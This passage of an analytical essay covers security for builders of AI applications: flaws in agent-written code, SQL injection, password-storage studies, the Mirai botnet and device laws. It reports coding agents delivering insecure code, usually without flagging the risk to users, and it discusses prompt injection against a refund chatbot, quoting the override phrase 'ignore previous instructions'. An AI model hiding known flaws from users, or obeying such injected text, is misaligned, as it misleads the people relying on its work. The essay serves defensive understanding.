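The detailed technical request nearly doubled the rate. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed the specification more literally and relied less on its own judgement about security. A builder with a little technical knowledge may therefore get a worse result than one who just describes the feature, although the experiment tested only one style of detailed request.

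Agents don't reliably warn the user either. The flaw came back in 434 of the 1,680 runs. In 344 of those, the agent did not acknowledge the risk. In the other 90, it noted the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a comment or a recommendation in place of a fix. A shop owner who can't read code is unlikely to find a comment in it. Users may not raise the subject either. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 and found that people seldom asked whether the code they had requested was secure.

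Asking coding agents for secure code seems to help more than it did in 2025. Mawson describes a benchmark of 186 programming tasks on which an agent using Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, produced working solutions 57% of the time but secure ones only 11.8% of the time. Adding security warnings to the tasks made little difference. The GPT-5.6 models responded much better to the right request, though the improvement can't be measured because the two tests are too different.

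The kinds of flaw are also changing. In 2026 the security company Xint had AI build new applications and rework an existing one, then scanned them for flaws. It expected many injection flaws but found hardly any, according to SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws*. The most common flaw, accounting for 93 of the 434, was a lack of limits on how much visitors could use the application, which can cause crashes or large bills. The shop would risk large bills because it pays the provider for every message its chatbot handles. Faulty permission checks were 11% of the flaws in the small new applications and 28% in the large existing one, so agents may handle permissions less reliably as an application grows. Xint sells automated security testing and scanned only a few applications.

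Recent models still make serious security mistakes. Improta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 600 tasks chosen because they often lead to faulty code, and a scanner found security weaknesses in its code for about a third of them. Infinum's *Security Gaps in Vibe-Coded Applications* describes three applications built with Gemini Pro. All three had exploitable flaws, including one built with explicit instructions to follow an OWASP security guide.

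These tests cover ordinary web security. There is much less evidence on whether an agent asked only to build a support chatbot will also cap refunds, filter the model's replies or write hostile test conversations.

### Faster tools for finding flaws

Obscurity used to give small websites some protection, because few skilled attackers would spend an afternoon on one. Automated audits weaken that protection. Deng and colleagues' four audits took about 39 minutes of computing time per application, or 128 hours for all 200 applications, and Xint's scans took 30 minutes per application. Bolster's *Vibe Coding Security Risks* reports that attackers already scan the internet for the typical flaws of vibe-coded applications, although a security company ran the scan it describes, which covered 5,600 live applications.

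Owners can use the same tools before they publish, and may not need much expertise to understand the results. Only 56% of the flaws that the automated audits flagged were real, but the figure rose to 92% after the second agent had checked and shortened the list. An owner could simply tell the coding agent to fix everything on the shortened list. Lovable already has a security scan that shows warnings and can fix problems automatically, according to *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025).

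However, the owner has to scan again after every change, because an attacker needs only one flaw. The platform is better placed to run these scans than a shop owner who doesn't know they exist. An audit as thorough as the one by Deng and colleagues uses about 14 million tokens per application, so a platform might run a lighter scan each time a customer publishes and save the full audit for applications that store personal data or handle payments.

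## Insecure web applications and what made them safer

Inexperienced programmers also built many of the websites of the late 1990s and 2000s, and a lot of those sites had a flaw much like prompt injection. The flaw has since become much rarer. If that happened mainly because programmers learned about it, teaching integrators is a promising way to make AI applications safer. If better tools were the main reason, providers and framework makers can probably improve safety more than any course could.

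### How SQL injection works

Most websites keep their data in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. Suppose the shop has a page where customers type an order number to see when a parcel will arrive. A programmer who is new to security might write the start of the command and join whatever the customer typed to the end:

`"SELECT delivery_date FROM orders WHERE number = " + input`

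If the customer types 4471, the database returns one date, but if somebody types `4471 OR 1=1`, the database treats the extra text as part of the command. Because `1=1` is always true, every order matches and the database returns all the dates. This is called *SQL injection*, and an attacker can sometimes use it to change the entire database or run code on the database server, according to David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

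A *parameterised query* removes the cause. The programmer writes the whole command in advance, with a question mark where the value belongs, and the program supplies the customer's text separately:

`"SELECT delivery_date FROM orders WHERE number = ?", input`

The database now treats the text only as a value, so it looks for an order numbered "4471 OR 1=1" and finds none. The safe version takes no more code than the unsafe one, and both work equally well when an honest customer types an order number, so a programmer who has never heard of SQL injection has no reason to prefer the safe one.

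### How far it has declined

David C dates the first descriptions of SQL injection to the 1990s and its peak to around 2010. By then SQL databases had become a core part of many websites, but few of those sites had dealt with the risk. After a decade of breaches and leaks, better defaults and methods took over, and he says the flaw is now rare in websites.

Java's standard database library had offered parameterised queries, a complete fix for SQL injection, since 1997. The problem kept growing for more than a decade afterwards, although the fix was available to anyone who knew about it.

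No single dataset measures the share of vulnerable websites over the whole period, but some of the best early figures come from the security company WhiteHat. Dark Reading's *security tradeoffs in web app development platforms* reports that WhiteHat found SQL injection flaws in nearly 40% of websites built with ColdFusion, compared with 14% of those built with Struts, another web development platform. The gap might be due to the platforms' defaults or to the kind of programmer who chose each platform.

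Recent counts of known flaws in software products are less encouraging. According to AppSec Santa's *software vulnerability statistics*, SQL injection rose to second place in the 2025 edition of a list of the most common dangerous weaknesses. The nonprofit MITRE compiled the list from 39,080 flaws reported between June 2024 and June 2025. In *the state of sql injections*, Aikido, a company that sells security tools, counted 2,264 cases in 2023 and expected more than 2,400 in 2024. But over the same year, SQL injection's share of all flaws found fell by 14% in open-source projects and 17% in closed-source ones.

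These figures don't necessarily contradict David C. The number of reported flaws grows when there is more software and when more people search it for flaws, and a flaw in an obscure accounting program counts as much as one in a popular product. The typical website can therefore be much safer than in 2010 even as that number rises. But "rare" is too strong for software written without supervision. In the audit of 200 vibe-coded applications, 54% had an injection flaw, a category that includes SQL injection.

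The remedy does not cover the part of a command that sets the order of the results, because a question mark can stand for a value but not for the name of the column to sort by. Programmers have to check that part themselves, for instance against a list of permitted columns. The vulnerability database GCVE lists a critical flaw from February 2026 in this part of a command in FacturaScripts, an open-source accounting program.

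### Two hundred places to get right

Programmers who understand injection still make mistakes because they have to prevent it in so many places. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, a 2024 article by the Google security engineer Christoph Kern, notes that a large web application can have hundreds of places where a single omission compromises all of it.

Suppose an application has 200 such places and its programmers handle each one correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the application has no flaw is 0.99^200, or about 13%. On average it will have two flaws. The table compares ways to increase the chance of having none.

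| Change | Places left to the programmers | Success at each place | Chance of no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 99% | 13% |
| Training halves the errors | 200 | 99.5% | 37% |
| Training prevents nine errors in ten | 200 | 99.9% | 82% |
| A default covers 190 places | 10 | 99% | 90% |
| A default covers 190 places and training halves the errors | 10 | 99.5% | 95% |

Training would have to prevent 95% of errors to match the default alone, and that is a lot to expect from a course. If the default covered all 200 places, the programmers could not cause errors by forgetting.

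The result depends heavily on assuming that mistakes are independent, which suits lapses of attention better than ignorance. A success rate of 99% could also mean that one programmer in a hundred has never heard of the danger and gets all 200 places wrong, while the other 99 make no mistakes. In that case 99% of applications would have no flaw, and teaching that programmer would fix the rest.

The risk from lapses also depends on the size of the application. The shop's website might have only ten places where a customer's text reaches the database. A programmer who gets each one right 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of getting all ten right, so lapses are a smaller risk for the shop than for Google, and the shop's bigger risk is a developer who doesn't know the rule at all.

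### Nine teams and one website

Finifter and Wagner (2011), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, found both kinds of error in websites built for a programming contest. Nine professional teams each had 30 hours to build the same site, which let members take a personality test and look for people to contact. Three teams worked in Java, three in Perl and three in PHP. The programmers had seven to ten years' experience on average, and all were familiar with security practices from their jobs. The contest instructions didn't mention security.

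Finifter reviewed all the code by hand, and the researchers ran an automated attack tool against each site. They found 91 flaws, with at least four on every site. They also recorded how much protection each team's frameworks offered against each kind of flaw.

| Level of protection | What the programmer has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | Nothing, and cannot remove it without giving up the framework | Tokens that stop other websites from forging a visitor's requests |
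| Opt-out | Nothing, unless they deliberately go around it | A database library that builds safe queries |
| Opt-in | Switch it on once | Secure storage for passwords |
| Manual | Remember to use it every time | A filter for text that visitors have written |

Automatic protection worked best for keeping track of who is logged in. All seven teams whose frameworks handled this automatically got it right, and the two teams without such protection got it wrong. Four teams had frameworks with an opt-in feature for password storage, and all four stored passwords insecurely. The only team with opt-out protection stored them securely, as did one team with no framework support.

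For 30 of the 91 flaws, the team had correctly used the relevant manual protection elsewhere in the same application. These programmers already knew how to apply the remedy, so another lesson would have taught them little. Similarly, of the 20 flaws that the reviewer missed but the automated tool found, eight resembled flaws he had spotted elsewhere on the same site.

Other results point to a lack of knowledge or effort. One Perl team's application had 33 flaws, mainly because it had no protection against *cross-site scripting*, in which an attacker's text runs as code in other visitors' browsers. One conversation with a knowledgeable colleague might have prevented most of these flaws.

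SQL injection does not fit the case for defaults very well. Only one team had automatic protection against it, yet the nine sites had just four SQL injection flaws in total. These programmers were experienced, and their knowledge evidently helped them mostly avoid the problem by hand, several years before David C's estimate of its peak.

Finifter and Wagner call even their strongest results only suggestive. Three of their 19 statistical tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The teams also chose their own tools, so careful programmers may have picked the safer frameworks.

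### Making unsafe code impossible to run

Google has gone furthest in taking the decision away from programmers. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) explains how this works for SQL injection. Ordinary database libraries accept any text as a command, and text carries no record of where it came from. Google's internal library accepts only a type called `TrustedSqlString`, which can be made from text a programmer wrote into the program but not from text that arrives while the program is running. If a programmer tries to join a customer's input to a command, the build fails with an error.

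The programmer no longer needs to know the rule. Kern recommends that the error message point to the safe alternative, and argues that this teaches more effectively than a compulsory course because programmers get the advice when they need it. Anyone with a good reason to use the unsafe version has to get permission from a group of experts.

Kern reports that SQL injection is now "essentially a nonissue" in Google's own code. Around 2014, each large application such as Gmail had tens of cross-site scripting flaws a year. By 2024, the total for all applications built on the new frameworks was in the low single digits. Nobody had ever reported a cross-site scripting flaw in the web version of Google Photos. Kern says Google had tried education and searching for bugs after the fact, but neither had worked well enough.

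This is Google's account of its own success. It has no comparison group, and other things changed at the company over those ten years. The account is still convincing because the drop was large and code that fails to build can't reach customers.

Google's approach still requires expertise, but from fewer people. A small team of security engineers maintains the safe components for many thousands of web developers, and Kern stresses that designing such components is difficult. Reducing the number of people who need to be experts matters for AI applications, where a few providers and popular frameworks serve millions of integrators.

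Google can also impose a rule on its own programmers more easily than a framework maker can impose one on customers. A framework that suddenly rejected old code would break many working websites, and some owners would put off the update. Even Google exempted some older components.

### Programmers who were secure when asked

Experiments on password storage let researchers distinguish what programmers know from what they do. A website should store each user's password as a *hash*, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. If it stored passwords in readable form, anyone who stole the database could log in as any user. It should also add a *salt*, random text that makes identical passwords produce different hashes.

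The series began in a laboratory. For *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues gave 20 computer science students a programming task and interviewed them afterwards. Their *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018) extended the experiment to 40 students. Each had eight hours to build the registration page for a university social network. The researchers told half of them to store the passwords securely and told the other half only that the study was about how easy certain programming tools were to use.

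None of the 20 students who weren't asked to store passwords securely did so, and only two tried. Of the 20 who were asked, 14 tried and 12 succeeded. Half of each group used Spring, a framework with a built-in feature for secure password storage, but nobody in the group that wasn't asked used the feature successfully. Students who used the feature after being asked produced consistently strong results, while results without the feature varied widely.

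The 20 students who had no instruction gave different reasons:

- Eight didn't know that hashing and salting mattered.
- Two wrongly thought that their solution was already secure.
- Three put getting the page to work first.
- Two said that security wasn't part of the task.
- Three knew that it was necessary but gave no reason for leaving it out.
- Two tried and gave up.

About half therefore lacked the knowledge, and most of the rest had it but did not act on it. Some may have exaggerated their knowledge to avoid embarrassment. The number of security courses a student had taken made no significant difference, but most had taken one or none, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of thorough training.

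Students might also take less care in a laboratory than at work. To check this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up and hired freelance programmers for a similar job (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). Of the 21 programmers who received no request for security, 4 stored passwords securely in the first version they delivered, compared with 13 of the 21 who received one. The researchers then asked those who had left passwords in plain text to store them securely, and the fix took a median of about three hours.

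The freelancers' work also shows the limits of instructions. Of the 13 who succeeded after being asked, seven scored three or less on a seven-point scale of quality, often because they had used MD5, an outdated method. Others used Base64, which only rewrites text in a different set of characters that anyone can convert back. One of them believed it was "very tough to decrypt". An instruction made programmers try, but their results depended on what they knew or what code they found to copy.

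Half of the freelancers were offered €200 and the rest €100. In the better-paid group, 11 of 22 delivered a secure first version, compared with 6 of 20 in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real effect. One programmer asked for another €20 to add security, which clients often have to pay for.

Developers still needed the instruction when they had AI assistants. In *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with 80 freelancers between February and June 2024. All were allowed to use AI, and the researchers told half to use it.

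| Instruction | First versions that left passwords readable |
|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 |
| Use an AI tool | 17 of 20 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 of 20 |
| Both | 6 of 20 |

Yardim and colleagues give seven for the last group in one place, but their list of submissions has six, which is consistent with their total of 41.

In the group with both instructions, all 13 participants who used AI protected the passwords, while six of the seven who ignored the instruction to use it left them unprotected. This gap may overstate how much AI helped, because people who ignore one instruction may be more likely to ignore another.

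In an accompanying study of students, one participant adopted all of ChatGPT's suggestions except the secure method it had recommended among them. A current coding agent writes the whole application, so users have fewer chances to leave out the secure part. But in the tests of GPT-5.6, asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate at which security flaws came back, which shows that the model, like the programmers, could do better work than it did unprompted.

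Asking takes little effort, but somebody has to know to ask. The shop's owner might request "a chatbot that can handle refunds" and assume that any competent developer will make it safe. The freelancers' results suggest that this is a poor assumption.

### Safe tools that are hard to use

Programmers who know that protection is necessary can still implement it incorrectly if the tool is confusing. *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (Egele, Brumley and colleagues, 2013) automatically checked 11,748 Android applications that used the system's encryption tools and found at least one mistake in 10,327 of them, or 88%.

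The developers of these applications had at least used encryption, unlike most of the students who had no instruction. The tools' defaults were part of the problem. If a Java programmer chose AES, a strong and widely used encryption method, but didn't specify a mode, the default was typically one that leaves repeated patterns in the data visible. Programmers needed specialist knowledge to notice the flaw.

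The 88% figure probably overstates the danger. Later studies found similar rates of 87–96%, but Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) point out in *To Fix or Not to Fix* that earlier work had not examined whether the reported mistakes were valid or how serious they were. For example, an application that uses a weak hash to check whether a file has changed may break a rule without putting anyone at risk.

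The result is still a warning for makers of AI tools. An optional filter with five categories and three strength levels may protect an expert's application, but a beginner can switch it on, choose the wrong settings and believe that nothing more is needed.

### No parameterised query for prompts

SQL injection and prompt injection both start when a program combines untrusted text with its own instructions, but David C considers the comparison dangerous. A parameterised query works because a database can keep commands and values separate, but a language model has no such separation.

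David C prefers to think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a *confused deputy* is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. The shop's chatbot can issue refunds and customers can't, so a customer who talks it into a refund has confused a deputy. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary program with this flaw, but he argues that they can only limit what a confused model does, and that a model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

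Experience with web security can therefore mislead a developer. David C has noticed that many security professionals assume prompt injection works like SQL injection. Someone who assumes this may look for the equivalent of the question mark, install a product marketed as stopping attacks, and then give the chatbot too many privileges. Blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" fails because an attacker can reword them endlessly.

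The calculation for the 200 places also applies to repeated attacks. If a filter stops 99% of hostile messages and an attacker sends 200 different ones, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets through, again assuming independence. A parameterised query stops all of them, so sending more doesn't help the attacker.

David C recommends logging what the model reads and writes and which tools it requests, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed requests may give an early warning. The shop could alert its developer whenever the refund code rejects several requests from the same account.

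David C warns that if developers add AI to most applications without designing for prompt injection, "a similar wave of breaches may follow". Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* went further than his article, reporting that the new wave would probably exceed the earlier one. The forecast is still hard to test, because SQL injection took more than a decade to peak after it was first described, and prompt injection was named only in 2022. A few years without a comparable wave would therefore be weak evidence against him, although companies are adopting AI much faster than they once adopted databases.

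### Defaults for a chatbot's tools

The lack of a complete fix weakens the case for relying on defaults inside the model, but not for defaults in the code around it. A framework could refuse to run any tool that spends money until the developer has set a limit. It could also take the customer's identity from the website's login unless the developer chose otherwise. As with Google's `TrustedSqlString`, the developer would get the safe version without having to know about the danger. CaMeL applies much the same idea to a model's actions by checking where information came from before every tool call.

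These defaults can't do as much as parameterised queries did, because the rule against SQL injection, that a customer's text should never become part of a command, is the same for every website. The rules for a chatbot's tools differ from one business to the next. One shop may want to let a husband ask about his wife's order, while a clinic must not let him see her test results.

Web frameworks had this difficulty long ago with *authorisation bypass*, in which users access things they have no right to. Finifter and Wagner knew of no framework that prevented it automatically, because prevention requires a correct policy for the particular application. Fifteen years later, the closely related problem of broken access control was the most common flaw in the audit of vibe-coded applications. Broken access control is a better guide than SQL injection to what integrators can expect, because limiting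 the damage from prompt injection depends largely on access control.

A framework can still make the developer write a policy. If the refund tool won't start without a limit, even a developer who has never heard of prompt injection has to choose one. Some will enter 1,000,000 just to get the tool running. Most of them would probably choose a sensible limit if the default were zero and a note explained that customers may be able to get the model to issue any refund up to the limit.

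Until such defaults are common, integrators have to rely on their own knowledge, as the contest teams did when they avoided SQL injection by hand. David C therefore puts developer awareness first in his advice. The most useful lesson for the shop's developer would be a short one about which decisions not to leave to the model.

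## Connected devices and security left unpaid for

Unlike web developers, who can usually correct their own code, companies that sell cheap internet-connected cameras often can't fix a flaw they learn about, because another company wrote the software inside. As with AI applications, many small firms in the camera trade build on parts from a few large suppliers. The trade also provides ten years of evidence on what happens when companies leave known flaws in place.

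### One supplier and a hundred brands

XiongMai, a company in Hangzhou, China, makes the electronics and software for security cameras and the recorders that store their video. It sells few if any products under its own name, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA's *Hangzhou Xiongmai Technology Co., Ltd XMeye P2P Cloud Server*. Other companies put their own labels on the devices, which is called *white labelling*.

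*Millions Of Xiongmai Video Surveillance Devices Can Be Hacked Via Cloud Feature*, by the Austrian security firm SEC Consult, lists more than 100 such brands. By default, every device connected to XiongMai's cloud service so that owners could watch the video on their phones. The administrator's password was blank, and setup didn't require owners to choose one. Even owners who set a strong password were exposed, because a second, undocumented account had the password "tluafed" ("default" backwards). The devices also installed software updates without checking who had made them.

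SEC Consult estimated that at least 9 million of these devices were online in March 2018, based on a random sample of 0.02% of the possible device numbers. XiongMai had seven months' notice of the flaws and fixed none of them. It then told KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a security news site, that it had removed the hidden account from newer software, but the head of SEC Consult's research lab found no sign of any of the promised fixes.

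The brands were badly placed to help. KrebsOnSecurity found that about half of them didn't have a website. A firm that only puts its name on the box probably employs no programmers and has no access to XiongMai's code. But the security company Pen Test Partners examined more than 30 brands of recorder and found a few that were well secured despite using the same chipset as insecure ones.

A similar case came to light in May 2026. *Over 1 Million Baby Monitors, Security Cameras Exposed Through Meari Flaws* (Underhill, 2026) describes weaknesses at Meari Technology, whose hardware, apps and cloud service support more than 300 camera brands. Consumer Reports names Anran as one of them, and Anran is also on SEC Consult's 2018 list of XiongMai brands. If it is the same company, it has at least twice sold products under its own name that contained another firm's security flaws.

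### How far the comparison with AI goes

In this comparison, XiongMai corresponds to the provider and the camera brand to the integrator. The table shows where the two trades differ.

| | Cheap cameras | AI applications |
|---|---|---|
| Main supplier | XiongMai or Meari, unknown to most buyers | OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, all household names |
| Seller's own work | Sometimes only a label | The code, tools and instructions around the model |
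| Security expertise | Little sign of it at XiongMai | Mostly at the provider |
| Repairing the supplier's part | Often requires an update on every device | The provider can change a hosted model or its filters overnight |
| If the seller abandons the product | It can keep running for decades | It usually stops when the provider retires the model |

Connected devices stay in use for a long time. *Mirai and Its Heirs*, from the internet-scanning company Censys, reports that in July 2026 more than 500,000 machines were still running Boa, a web server program discontinued in 2005. Device makers often receive Boa in the software kit that comes with a chip, and may not know it is there. Owners generally can't replace it themselves, because the device accepts only a complete software package from its maker.

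An abandoned chatbot will usually stop working much sooner, when the provider retires its model, unless it uses an alias or a downloaded open-weight model. The provider can improve the model but can't repair the integrator's own code, so if the shop's refund tool has no cap, it will still have none after the model improves.

Meari resembles an AI provider more than XiongMai's older devices do, because it runs a cloud service that its brands share. It can fix a fault in that service for every brand at once, but until it does, they are all exposed.

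### The Mirai botnet

In 2016 attackers showed how much damage such devices could do together. A *botnet* is a group of hijacked machines under one attacker's control, and Mirai was a program that built botnets from cameras, recorders and home routers. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, followed it for seven months, partly by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses for its attempts to find new victims. It spread in four steps:

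1. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for devices that accepted remote logins.
2. When it found one, it tried ten combinations of username and password, picked at random from a list of 62 common defaults.
3. If a combination worked, it sent the details to the attacker's server.
4. Another program logged in and installed Mirai, and the new device began searching too.

If each combination was equally likely to be tried, any one visitor had about a 16% chance of getting into a device that used one of the 62 combinations, but the chance that at least one of ten visitors would get in was 83%. Restarting the device removed Mirai but left the password unchanged, so Mirai could soon infect it again.

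Mirai infected its first devices on August 1, 2016. Within a minute, 834 devices were searching for others to infect. Mirai had infected about 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The number then levelled off at between 200,000 and 300,000, peaked at 600,000 in late November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

Its operators used it for *distributed denial-of-service attacks*, in which many devices send a target so much traffic that it can't serve its real visitors. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 15,194 attacks in five months. One in September sent 623 gigabits per second to the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs, 35 times the size of the average attack on the site. An October attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted Amazon, Netflix and PayPal. The attacker was probably aiming at gaming services that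 used Dyn.

It is unclear how many of the devices were XiongMai's. SEC Consult blames the company for a large part of the attacks, and Pindrop reports that the security company Flashpoint found XiongMai components in a large percentage of infected devices. Antonakakis and colleagues name six manufacturers as having the most infected devices, including Dahua, Huawei and Cisco but not XiongMai. They could identify only about a third of the device records they collected, though, and white-label products rarely mention XiongMai, so they could easily have missed it.

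In November a variant of Mirai attacked a flaw in home routers and knocked about 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's customers offline. The company soon fixed the flaw, with little work for its customers, because it could update the routers remotely. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* recommends making automatic updates compulsory and ending default passwords. However, the attackers had got in through the system for managing the routers remotely, so a channel that lets a supplier fix every device at once also needs strong protection.

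### Botnets in 2025 and 2026

Mirai's creators published its code in 2016, and other attackers have been adapting it since. One descendant, Aisuru, controlled an estimated 300,000 devices in October 2025, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). Most were routers, cameras and recorders with outdated software or factory settings. In *Aisuru botnet*, Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from botnet attacks, puts the number at about 500,000. In November 2025, Aisuru and its offshoot Kimwolf launched a record attack of 31.4 terabits per second that lasted only 35 seconds, according to The Hacker News (2026).

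On March 19, 2026, American authorities seized servers and internet domains that controlled these two botnets and two others, while Canada and Germany acted against the people running them. The four botnets had infected more than three million devices in total, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026).

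| Period | Botnet | Infected devices | Largest attack, in terabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | Mirai | 200,000–300,000, briefly 600,000 | 0.6 (on Krebs's site) |
| October 2025 | Aisuru | 300,000–500,000 | 29.7 |
| Up to March 2026 | Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad | More than 3 million | 31.4 |
| After the seizures | Botnets that split from Kimwolf | 8–9 million active a day | No figure |

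Attack size is a poor guide to the number of insecure devices. In October 2025, Aisuru had no more devices than Mirai had at its peak, but its biggest attack was nearly 50 times as strong as the one on Krebs's site, probably in large part because home connections and devices are faster now. Device counts are also rough, and analysts measure them differently. Akamai, another company that helped with the operation, estimated that Aisuru and Kimwolf had between one and four million devices.

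The seizures had a short-lived effect. Seizing servers leaves the insecure devices online, where other attackers can use them. Censys found that only 9% of Aisuru's known control servers were still active afterwards, but within four months the number of known servers was more than double its level before the seizures. This count relies on public reports, so the increase may be partly due to more people looking. The last row of the table comes from the network company Nokia, which found that Kimwolf had split into more than 20 competing botnets and that daily active devices had risen from about one million.

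### Why sellers leave flaws unfixed

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that security tends to fail when the people who could provide it don't suffer from its absence. He also argued that buyers can't tell whether a product is secure, so they won't pay more for one that is, and a maker who spends money on security loses sales to one who doesn't. In 2016 Bruce Schneier, a writer on security, applied this argument to connected devices and compared their insecurity to pollution, because it harms people who neither made nor bought the device.

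Suppose securing a camera costs *c*, an insecure one causes harm worth *h* on average, and the maker bears a share *s* of that harm. The world is better off with the secure camera whenever *c* is less than *h*, but the maker gains only if *c* is less than *s* × *h*. If *c* is $2, *h* is $10 and *s* is 5%, the maker would spend $2 to save 50 cents. Training may lower *c* by making the work quicker, and it can help a maker who underestimates *h*. But it does not change *s*, so this maker would leave the camera insecure even after excellent training.

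Mirai fits this explanation well. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infected devices, while half of the targets were in the United States. An infected camera could keep working normally for its owner while it attacked a distant website. Some victims of the later botnets told the U.S. Justice Department that they had lost tens of thousands of dollars, and nothing suggests that any device maker paid for those losses.

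XiongMai also knew about its flaws, so ignorance can't explain why it left them unfixed. Zach Wikholm, an analyst at Flashpoint, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company ignored warnings mainly because it doesn't answer directly to camera buyers, who mostly want a low price. After Mirai, XiongMai promised to recall millions of devices, but according to Wikholm it never did. Dahua and Huawei, which are much better known, did take steps to make their devices more secure.

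Panesar, Neve and colleagues check every year whether device makers give security researchers a way to report flaws. In *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (2026), 92% of the 48 makers that sell to businesses did, compared with 41% of the 491 that sell to consumers. Business customers can ask about security before they sign a contract, but they may also buy from larger and more skilled companies, so incentives probably explain only part of the gap.

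Censys gives more weight to education. Makers advertise routers as "plug and play", so owners assume a working connection is secure and leave the factory password in place. That must account for some infections. But Flashpoint's researchers found that owners of devices with XiongMai components could not feasibly change the password, so education would not have helped them.

### Who pays when an AI application fails

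AI integrators bear a different share of the harm than camera makers do, and their share varies widely with the kind of failure.

| Failure | Who suffers first | Cost to whoever built it |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's chatbot pays false refunds | The shop | All of it |
| Visitors run up a large model bill | The shop | All of it |
| The chatbot gives a stranger a customer's address | The customer | Little, unless somebody finds out |
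| A toy tells a child where to find knives | The child | Lost sales and access to the model, if somebody exposes it |
| A chatbot plugin accepts forged messages | The websites that use it | Little, unless they switch to another plugin |

The shop has good reason to cap refunds, so if its developer leaves out the cap, the cause is probably ignorance or haste. Training could help with ignorance. A leaked address is more like the camera case, because the shop might never hear about the leak and the customer might never learn where it started.

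Sellers have reason to protect their reputation when a failure is visible, the product has a name, and buyers or suppliers can stop dealing with them. All three conditions held for the Kumma bear, which improved after OpenAI cut off its maker. But Alilo's bunny failed again despite the bad publicity, and publicity can't put pressure on an unknown maker, such as the one behind the plush toy the BBC tested.

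Hidden software flaws get less attention. Kaya and colleagues warned plugin makers about forged messages, but most of them did not fix the flaw, and the websites using their plugins carried most of the risk. Moltbook's founder, whose own site was at risk, acted within hours of a warning.

Model providers have more to lose than XiongMai did, because they sell under their own names and newspapers mention them when a toy goes wrong. This gives them a reason to supply safe defaults. But they also have a reason not to be too cautious, because they lose customers if their filters block ordinary work.

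### What the device laws have changed

If sellers don't bear the harm from insecure devices, a law can make selling them expensive. In April 2024 the UK banned universal default passwords on consumer devices. Makers must also publish a way to report flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by requiring makers to provide secure default settings and repair flaws after sale. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, makers have had to report actively exploited flaws to the authorities since September 11, 2026, and most other duties begin on December 11, 2027. In the United States, the federal security label for consumer devices is voluntary.

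Panesar and colleagues have the longest record of how makers responded.

| Year | Makers with a way to report flaws |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | 13.3% |
| 2020 | 18.9% |
| 2021 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 27.1% |
| 2023 | 24.0% |
| 2024 | 35.6% |
| 2025 | 40.5% |

The share of companies with a reporting policy has risen by about 4.5 percentage points a year since 2022, almost exactly the rate before then. The jump in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that the UK law had an effect, since it followed a dip in 2023, when the researchers greatly expanded their sample. The law may still have helped, because the sample keeps gaining new companies, which may pull the share down. Only 24% of the 68 that joined in 2025 had a reporting policy.

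There is better evidence in whether makers' policies say when they will respond to a report, as UK law requires. The share of makers that do so more than doubled in 2024 and reached 27.7% in 2025, and some of the new policies mention the UK law.

The researchers also looked at the makers of the most popular connected products in large shops. In British shops, the share of these makers with a way to report flaws rose from 73% to 86% in 2025. It rose from 61% to 77% in European shops and from 45% to 78% in American shops, although the United States has no comparable federal law. Makers may be using one policy worldwide, which would spread the effect of the British rules. Some of the American rise may also come from leaving out less popular brands, because the researchers capped each shop's sample at 15 makers in 2025, and Walmart's had included 29 the year before.

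A maker can publish a policy for reporting flaws without anyone reading the reports. Tefal's product manuals give a web address for reporting flaws, but in 2025 the page no longer loaded. A maker can also follow the rule on passwords and still sell a device with other weaknesses. Aisuru's operators search for new flaws in device software, and Kimwolf gets into home networks through other compromised equipment, so unique passwords would stop only some of their attacks.

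None of these figures measures whether fewer devices are joining botnets. The growth of botnets since 2024 doesn't prove that the laws failed, either, because many infected devices are in countries such as Brazil, and old devices stay in use for years. If cameras last seven years and shops sell the same number every year, about 63% of those in use in Britain today were sold before its law took effect in April 2024. A fair test would compare infection rates for models sold before and after the ban, in Britain and in a country without one. The EU's law will take even longer to show results, because most of its requirements won't cover devices already on the market in December 2027 unless their makers substantially modify them.

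## Who is responsible in law

A shop can blame a flaw in its chatbot on the company that supplied the model. The EU's AI Act places duties on both the company that trained the model and the company that built the application. American state laws on frontier AI cover only the companies that train the largest models. In both the EU and the US, product liability and ordinary civil law may decide who pays when something goes wrong.

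### The shop's duties under the AI Act

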